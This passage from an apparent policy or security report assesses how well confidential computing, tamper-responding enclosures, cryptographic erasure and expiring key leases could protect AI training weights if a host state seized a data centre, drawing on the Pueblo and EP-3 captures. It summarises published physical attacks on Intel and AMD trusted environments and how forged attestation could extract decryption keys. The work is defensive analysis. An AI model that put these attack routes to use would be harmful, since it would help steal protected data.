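Published accounts disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts its accelerator memory (HBM). *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) says that the H100 leaves its HBM unencrypted and that Blackwell's B100 fixes this. The researchers couldn't test the claim because no cloud company was renting out B100s in confidential mode at the time. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that confidential computing on both Hopper and Blackwell controls access to HBM but leaves the contents as plaintext, because encryption would slow every memory access too much.

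NVIDIA's own documents don't make clear whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe link encryption in detail but never plainly state that the memory is encrypted too. One sentence mentions keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean that the memories themselves are encrypted or only that transfers between them are.

The NVIDIA release notes contain a better clue. They state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory. The B200 entry has no such statement, though it would have been an obvious place to mention HBM encryption if the B200 had it.

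Performance tests reveal little about whether a GPU encrypts its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential mode had no effect on the B200's HBM performance. One would expect this if the memory were unencrypted, but a fast enough encryption circuit might give the same result.

It is still unclear whether the B200 and B300 encrypt their HBM, but the evidence leans towards unencrypted memory, and operators should plan for that. Encrypted HBM would mainly protect against someone who reads the memory from outside the GPU, either by probing it or by recovering leftover data after a power cut. It wouldn't help against someone who has taken over the software inside the protected virtual machine, because the GPU decrypts data for that software.

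### What the protection costs

Most published measurements are for inference, which means using a finished model, and far fewer are for training. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured both on one server with eight B200s, changing only whether confidential mode was on.

| Workload | Hardware | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | One H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
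| Inference, well configured | B200 | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | B300 | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Training, 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | Eight B200s | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit | Eight B200s | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, same dense model, 8-bit | Eight B200s | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |

Training suffers more because the GPUs exchange more data. The arithmetic itself runs at nearly full speed, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. The 8-bit run loses more because its steps have less computing to do, so communication takes up a larger share of the time. (Badly configured inference can also lose 30 to 40%, mostly for reasons that software can fix.)

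A 13% slowdown would turn a 100-day run into a 113-day one. Operators might accept that to protect a frontier model, but the figure applies to a single server, and a replica in the example fills dozens of them. Servers in a training cluster normally send data directly from one GPU's memory to another's over the network. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this on their system, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU. That is at best a fifth of what each GPU can send to other racks in Wojdyla's cluster. Nobody seems to have published how much this slows a large training run.

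The same path is fast enough for checkpoints. If each of 384 GPUs loads its 36 GB share of the training state at 10 GB per second, the transfer takes less than four seconds.

A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually remove the bandwidth problem by letting a protected virtual machine exchange data directly with trusted devices, including network cards. TDISP needs support from the CPU, the GPU, the network card and the operating system. According to Gu and colleagues, initial support for the encrypted link reached Linux in February 2026, with more planned. Vera Rubin reduces the problem in the meantime, because less traffic leaves its 72-GPU domain. NVIDIA promises near-native performance for Vera Rubin in general terms but gives no figures for training.

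### Attackers the vendors exclude

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode is designed to withstand software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device that records traffic on the link between CPU and GPU. "Sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service are out of scope. Gu and colleagues cite opening the chip package to probe the HBM as an example of an excluded attack, which they consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

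These exclusions make sense for a cloud customer who worries about a dishonest administrator or another tenant. But a host state can bring in specialists from a national laboratory and has no deadline once it holds the building. Ruining a chip also matters little to it, because each site in the example has 3,840 accelerators.

But destructive laboratory work is a poor way to get the current training state, because removing a GPU from its server cuts the power and erases the weights in its memory. The chip still holds the built-in secret that the GPU uses to prove its identity. A government that extracted this secret could impersonate the GPU in later attestations. In the long term, a well-equipped laboratory therefore mainly threatens attestation, and through it the encrypted checkpoints on the site's disks.

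### Three attacks from 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on CPU environments: Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium, and WireTap and TEE.fail, both from groups that included Georgia Tech and Purdue University. All three required control of the server's software and physical access to the connection between the CPU and its memory modules. The Battering RAM team spent about $50 on parts, and the other two teams spent less than $1,000 each.

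| | Servers affected | What the researchers obtained | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Access to readable data in memory protected by Intel's SGX, and a way to make an altered AMD virtual machine pass attestation | Host memory contents and attestation |
| WireTap | Intel, with DDR4 memory | The key an Intel server uses to sign SGX attestation reports | Attestation |
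| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Keys and attestation, including for NVIDIA GPUs |

SGX, Intel's older environment, protects single programs instead of virtual machines, but it still matters for newer servers because Intel uses it to sign TDX attestation reports. TEE.fail, published in October, is the most relevant of the three to a training site, since current servers use DDR5 and TDX. It affects NVIDIA's GPUs indirectly, because GPU attestation relies on the CPU's attestation of the virtual machine using the GPU. Someone who can forge the CPU's report can therefore make an unprotected workload look protected.

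None of the researchers read model weights out of a GPU's memory. But a forged report could be just as damaging at a site with encrypted checkpoints, because a custodian who believes the report sends the data keys, and the host state can then decrypt all 14 TB.

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD announced no fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA pointed out that physical security at the site reduces the risk. That is reasonable advice for most customers, but in a seizure the host state controls the physical security. The attacks also show that the combined system misses one of NVIDIA's stated goals, listed by Nertney and Mandakolathur, that devices attached to DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers for this protection, which they don't promise.

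### Whether a sudden seizure leaves time for an attack

The strongest argument in defence of this hardware is that the researchers who attacked it prepared their machines in advance, fitting their equipment to a server before running the protected software on it. Soldiers who take over a running site find unmodified servers. They would generally have to turn a server off to fit equipment to its memory, which would destroy the session they want to read. The published attacks are therefore weak evidence of whether a host state could extract weights from a session that was already running when its soldiers arrived.

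This is a good argument as far as the current training state goes, but it has three weaknesses.

*The host state may have modified servers in advance.* The site stands on its territory for years and equipment passes through its customs, so it could modify a few servers during installation or repairs. This would reveal little of what is in memory, because each server holds only about 1% of a replica and the published attacks affect host memory, not HBM. To collect one complete model, the state would have to modify nearly a hundred servers that together hold a full replica, which would be hard to hide from inspectors.

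*A stolen attestation key can still be used after the seizure.* The host state could extract one at any time, even from a server it bought elsewhere. If the custodian accepts reports from any genuine Intel machine, one stolen key might be enough to request the data keys for all 96 servers. Custodians can limit this by keeping a list of the machines installed at the site and giving each machine only the data key for its own part of the checkpoint. A stolen attestation key would then expose only about 146 GB. The custodian should also stop releasing keys automatically as soon as it sees unusual activity at a site, since a seized site can produce reports that pass every check.

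*The session may not end.* A trusted execution environment doesn't limit how long a host state can keep captured machines running. Gu and colleagues cite about a dozen recent studies of security flaws in the Intel and AMD environments. The companies fix such flaws with updates, but operators abroad can't update a site they have lost. A host state that keeps the power on could wait months for someone to discover a new flaw, then use it on the captured machines. The protection is much stronger if the session has a time limit that the host state can't extend.

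With confidential mode on, a host state that seizes the cluster by surprise would probably need a flaw nobody has fixed yet, whereas without it the state could probably copy the weights within hours. This is inferred from what the published attacks required, since no one has tested a protected training cluster against a government. Against a patient host state, the hardware still makes an attack more expensive and more likely to be noticed, but it is not equivalent to keeping the weights out of the country.

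### Enclosures that respond to tampering

Another defense against physical attacks is an enclosure that detects tampering and erases the keys before anyone can get in. Banks and governments have used such devices for decades. IBM's cryptographic cards, for example, surround their circuits with a fine conductive mesh. If someone drills through it, or the temperature or voltage goes outside the normal range, the card destroys its keys. A key custodian abroad can already buy this protection for the hardware module that holds the private key.

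Accelerators are much harder to enclose than cryptographic cards. A card uses tens of watts, while a rack of current GPUs uses more than 100 kilowatts and needs coolant pipes, power cables and network fibres to pass through the enclosure. Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann have built a prototype, far smaller than a GPU rack, whose design may suit larger equipment. Its mesh spins around the protected circuits, so it can be coarse enough to let air through, and sensors detect any attempt to stop the rotation. Under a 2025 proposal called FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"), an accelerator and a security processor would share a tamper-responding enclosure. No one seems to have published a test of such an enclosure around a working data-centre accelerator.

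False alarms would be tolerable. Each site in the example needs 54 racks to hold its 3,840 accelerators at 72 GPUs per rack. If each rack's enclosure triggered by mistake once a year, the site would lose one rack's memory about once a week, and the other replicas could restore it. At the failure rate Meta reports, a site of this size already has an interruption every 12 hours.

Repairs are a bigger problem, because technicians have to open racks to replace broken parts, and each time the enclosure would erase its keys. Before the rack is sealed and the custodian trusts it again, someone has to confirm that the technicians added nothing. If only the host state's citizens do that check, the enclosure gives the other three countries very little protection, so they would need their own inspectors living near the site.

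## Erasing state or withdrawing keys during a seizure

A site can also try to destroy the training state before the host state copies it. A tamper-responding enclosure does this for a single rack when someone breaks in. Operators can also erase a whole site by remote command, or set it to erase itself when it loses contact with the other countries. Counting from the moment soldiers enter the building, the operators succeed if

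$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{erase}} < t_{\text{access}} + t_{\text{copy}}$$

The left side is the time they need to notice the seizure, decide that it is real and erase the data. The right side is the time the host state needs to get control of the machines and copy the data on them. Copying can be quick, since saving a checkpoint took about three minutes in the 405-billion-parameter Orbax test. Getting control might take days without passwords, or almost no time with an administrator's help.

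### Overwriting memory and drives

The simplest method is to overwrite the data with zeros. All the devices at a site can do this at once, so the time depends on the size and speed of one device, not the number of devices. The speeds below are round assumptions for current hardware.

| Device | Capacity | Assumed write speed | Time to overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | 200 GB | 8 TB per second | 0.025 seconds |
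| Host memory of one server | 1 TB | 400 GB per second | 2.5 seconds |
| Solid-state drive | 15 TB | 5 GB per second | 50 minutes |
| Hard disk | 20 TB | 250 MB per second | 22 hours |

Overwriting the accelerators' memory would probably take less time than stopping the training program and delivering the command. Cutting the power also erases memory, but host memory can keep some data for minutes afterwards, so overwriting it first is worth the extra seconds.

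Unencrypted drives take much longer to erase. Operators could start with the newest checkpoint, which would take 28 seconds to erase if its 14 TB were spread over 100 solid-state drives. But a site that follows Google's sample schedule also has up to 550 TB of older checkpoints, and the newest of those is only about an hour older than the one erased.

Overwriting can also miss data on solid-state drives, because they have spare storage that ordinary write commands can't reach. A July 2025 draft of NIST guidelines gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can address only 900 GB. User data may be anywhere in the full 1,024 GB. Many drives have a dedicated erase command that covers all the physical storage, but the operators have to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command correctly.

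### Cryptographic erasure

If the drives hold only ciphertext, the operators can destroy the key instead of the data. This is called cryptographic erasure, and it takes a fraction of a second no matter how many checkpoints depend on the key.

Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, give the current US guidance, which NIST published as Special Publication 800-88 Revision 2. It accepts cryptographic erasure under these conditions:

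- Encryption covers all the sensitive data on the device, with a strength of at least 128 bits, according to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software.
- The algorithm is one that NIST approves, and the implementation has passed validation against an international standard for cryptographic modules.
- The operator destroys the key so that nobody can recover it.
- The operator can trace the erasure afterwards, for example through a record of what it erased and when.

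NIST's draft classes cryptographic erasure as purging, which must make recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques. The draft assumes that a nation state has such techniques, so the standard is reasonable to apply to a host state.

AES-256 easily meets the strength requirement, but the other conditions are harder for a training site to meet. If a local drive holds even one readable crash dump, encryption doesn't cover all the sensitive data. Copies of the key are also a problem, because a data key may still be in host memory and a custodian may have several duplicates of the private key. NIST's announcement of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* mentions new guidance on when externally managed keys may be acceptable, which matters here because the keys are abroad.

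A custodian abroad can also keep the key but refuse to use it, which erases nothing and can be reversed if the alarm was false. But someone can be forced to use a key that still exists. If each site has its own key and the other sites have good checkpoints, the operators lose very little by destroying the seized site's key, and doing so protects the custodian from later pressure.

NIST wrote the guidelines for organisations that are reusing or disposing of equipment. Those organisations have time to check that the erasure worked, but operators who lose a site probably can't check anything.

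### Keys that expire

A host state can block an erase command by cutting the site's network cables. Expiring keys get around this by making silence the trigger. The site gets permission to run for a limited time, called a lease, and erases itself if the custodians abroad don't renew it. One way to do this is:

1. Each server generates a random number, starts a countdown and sends the number to the custodian.
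2. The custodian checks that the operators still control the site, then signs the number and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and replaces its old countdown with the new one.
4. If a countdown reaches zero, the server destroys its keys, overwrites its memory and switches off.

The random number prevents the host state from reusing an old approval. The countdown starts when the server sends the number, so the host state gains nothing by delaying the reply. The server must measure time with its own clock, because the host state could send it false time signals.

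Software alone can't enforce a lease against someone who controls the server, because an administrator can stop the program that tracks the time. A trusted execution environment would make the lease harder to defeat. But an administrator can usually pause a protected virtual machine, so the lease needs a clock that keeps running during a pause. No public product seems to combine such a clock with automatic erasure across a training cluster.

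### What erasure can't reach

None of these methods affects data that has already left the machines. If an insider copied a checkpoint for the host state last month, the state still has a checkpoint about a month old after the site's machines are erased.

Withdrawing a stored key doesn't affect a model that is already in memory, or a disk that a running server has already unlocked. The custodian therefore also needs a way to stop the machines.

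A lease expires even if the network is cut, but the custodian has to know about a seizure to stop renewing it. A host state that takes over quietly could leave the network connected and let the servers go on renewing their leases. It would then have until the custodian notices, plus whatever time remains on the lease. Custodians could require regular confirmation from staff, perhaps with a code word that signals duress, but the staff might be working for the host state.

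### The capture of the USS Pueblo

No government has seized a training site, but governments have captured military equipment while its crews were trying to destroy it. On 23 January 1968, North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American ship intercepting radio and radar signals off its coast. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a North Korean vessel approached at about noon, and at 2:25 p.m. the crew reported that destruction was still incomplete.

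*Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, by the US signals intelligence agency NSA, found that the crew spent only 20 to 40 minutes of that time destroying material. They had received an order to prepare for destruction fairly early but held back until the North Koreans opened fire. They burned papers in two or three trash cans and filled weighted bags with documents, but threw only one bag overboard. NSA estimated that North Korea captured 50 to 80% of the classified documents and that the crew destroyed about 5% of the interception equipment.

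The crew's tools were part of the problem. The U.S. Naval Institute lists fire axes, sledgehammers, two slow paper shredders and a small incinerator. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969) describes a room too crowded for anyone to swing a sledgehammer properly. The crew spent 15 to 20 minutes on one cipher machine and its rotors. They were still working on another after the North Koreans had boarded, and by then they couldn't find an axe or a sledgehammer.

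The ship also carried cipher keys that the crew should already have destroyed. Navy rules required them to destroy November's keys by 15 December and December's by 15 January. The Navy had mailed a list of what to destroy, but the post office returned it undelivered, and the keys stayed on board. Anyone who had recorded American messages from those two months could now use the keys to read them. NSA thought the Soviet Union might well have done so. NSA concluded that without the old keys, the risk to encrypted messages would have been negligible, apart from copies of messages on the ship.

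The capture of the cipher machines did less harm because NSA had designed them to stay secure if captured. NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment* explains that their security depended on keys that lasted at most 24 hours. The day after the capture, users of the main affected systems were ordered to stop using them, and NSA replaced the keys for future months before anyone used those keys.

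But this protection worked only if the other side had no other source of keys. Mobley (2015) points out in *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* that the Walker spy ring had been passing American keys to the Soviet Union since 1967, which NSA didn't know at the time. The Soviets might have been able to use those keys with the captured machines.

### The EP-3 on Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The damaged aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes later, according to a joint U.S. Navy and NSA investigation report made public through Edward Snowden's leaks. The 24 crew members stayed on board for about another 26 minutes before handing over the aircraft.

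The crew had to prepare to jump out before destroying anything, and one of them told The Intercept that about 20 minutes remained when destruction began (*Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China*, 2017). The investigators still concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out all the sensitive material. They blamed the loss mainly on poor training, since only one crew member had ever taken part in a destruction drill in flight. The aircraft also had no shredder, and its fire axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches long.

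Misunderstandings caused much of the loss. The officer responsible for the most sensitive computers thought the aircraft would come down in the sea, so the crew packed material away instead of throwing it out. They stowed one laptop undamaged in the galley. They threw another computer on the floor, but in a later laboratory test, this did not damage the hard drive. Someone used a box of cipher keys as a hammer until it burst open, and the crew lost time picking up the contents. Nobody searched the aircraft before leaving. The investigators believe that China copied and then shattered the drives of both computers.

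The crew did much better with the keys, throwing out an estimated 95% of the keys and codebooks and wiping the memory of all 16 cipher devices left on board. Within 15 hours, American authorities had replaced every captured key except one for GPS. That key had 250,000 users around the world and took 11 days to replace.

The investigators rated the damage to American encryption as low and the damage to tactical signals intelligence as medium. They attributed the difference to design. The cipher systems were built on the assumption that an enemy would eventually get the equipment, whereas the intelligence software relied on the crew to destroy it in time. They recommended developing encryption that would make a captured laptop useless.

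### How far the comparison holds

Automatic erasure would remove many of the crews' difficulties. A program can overwrite 200 GB of accelerator memory without anyone having to destroy the hardware by hand, and it can treat every server in the same way. Operators could also rehearse easily by erasing one of a site's ten replicas and restoring it from the others, which would show whether the command works on all 96 servers.

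Operators who aren't sure they are losing a site would still be tempted to wait, as the Pueblo's crew waited for gunfire, because destroying equipment is a needless loss if the threat passes. Old material would also remain a problem. A site with 40 old checkpoints is in much the same position as a ship with last year's keys, and its operators should delete what they don't need long before any emergency.

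The capture of a model is also harder to remedy than the capture of a cipher machine. New keys protected American messages after both captures, even though the other side had the machines. But if a host state captures readable weights, the operators can't make them unreadable afterwards. In this respect the weights are more like the software on the EP-3's laptops than like the plane's cipher devices.

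### What false alarms cost

A shorter lease gives the host state less time, but it also lets shorter network outages shut down the site. Suppose that during a 100-day run, a site loses contact with its custodians 20 times for 5 minutes, 4 times for an hour and once for 10 hours. Suppose also that after erasing itself, the site needs 2 hours to restart once contact returns, including approval and loading a checkpoint. A real operator would have to replace these assumed figures with ones from its own records.

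If the lease is full when an outage begins and the site trains normally until it expires, the costs are:

| Lease | Shutdowns | Time lost | Share of the site's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25 | 65 hours | 2.7% |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 21.5 hours | 0.9% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 8 hours | 0.3% |
| 24 hours | 0 | none | none |

With the 30-minute lease, a site loses half an hour to waiting and 2 hours to restarting in each one-hour outage, and 11.5 hours in total in the 10-hour outage. In a run that synchronises at every step, a site that has lost all its links can't contribute anyway, so the lease would add only the 10 hours spent on the five restarts.

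A 30-minute lease is probably short enough to stop soldiers who arrive without passwords, but it is too long to stop a host state that has an administrator ready to save a readable checkpoint in three minutes. A one-minute lease might stop that too, but only if the custodians noticed the seizure almost immediately, and it would cost three times as much. For most operators, a lease of between 30 minutes and 4 hours seems sensible.

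Two precautions would reduce the work lost to false alarms. Lease messages are tiny, so a site can send them over a satellite link when its cables fail. A write-only site can also save an encrypted checkpoint once half its lease has passed without a reply. The site then loses little work if the alarm is false, and the checkpoint gives the host state only more ciphertext if the seizure is real.

The worst false alarm would be a failure of the custodian, the system that renews all the leases. If it fails for 6 hours, all four sites erase their memory after 30 minutes and the whole run loses 7.5 hours. That is only 0.3% of a 100-day run, but every site's memory is empty at the same time, so the run can resume only if the operators have a complete checkpoint on disk and can still get the keys to it.

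### Who may trigger erasure

Staff at the site are the first to know about a seizure, but they are badly placed to respond. They may be facing soldiers, and if officials arrive with a court order, erasing the machines could be a crime under local law. With a lease, the site shuts down without anyone there having to act.

People abroad then have to make the decision. MacAskill's Forethought proposal for an international AGI project would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches at the data centres, as another safeguard against the United States. The proposal includes no voting rule for using the switches, although six members must agree to decrypt the weights. It also doesn't specify whether a switch would cut the power, erase the memory or destroy the chips.

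If any one of the nine member governments can use the switches, the project is exposed to the least reliable of them. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of triggering a switch by mistake or in bad faith, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is nearly 9%. Requiring six members to agree makes misuse much less likely, but reaching agreement might take longer than copying the weights. In either case, a government that controls the building could disconnect the switches before it moves against the others. A lease handles this better because disconnecting it starts the countdown.

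A country might trigger erasure to gain leverage in a trade dispute, or because it thinks its partners are getting too much from the project. It could also copy the training state at its own site, then erase the other three sites and continue alone. This would be the most damaging use of the switches, and a rule that lets any single country erase every site would make it easy.

In the four-country run, the three countries outside the host state could share the decision by voting on each renewal of the lease:

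| Approvals needed to renew | Refusals that stop the site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Three | One ally can keep a seized site running |
| Two of three | Two | Two allies can keep a seized site running |
| All three | One | Any one country can stop the site |

Requiring two of three partners to approve renewal looks best, because a single ally of the host state couldn't keep a site running and a single obstructive partner couldn't stop it. For sites in the United States under MacAskill's proposal, renewal could require approval from five of the other eight founding members, so it would take four refusals to stop a site. The governments would have to delegate these votes to officials on duty at all hours, or to software that approves renewals until an official objects.

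The operators can also limit what a trigger destroys. If it erases only memory and the keys on the site's own machines, the encrypted checkpoints survive, and misuse forces a restart but doesn't destroy the run. The restart still needs the custodians' approval, so a country that can both trigger erasure and block decryption can stop the run for as long as it chooses. If any three of the four governments can approve decryption, that country would need a second government to refuse as well.
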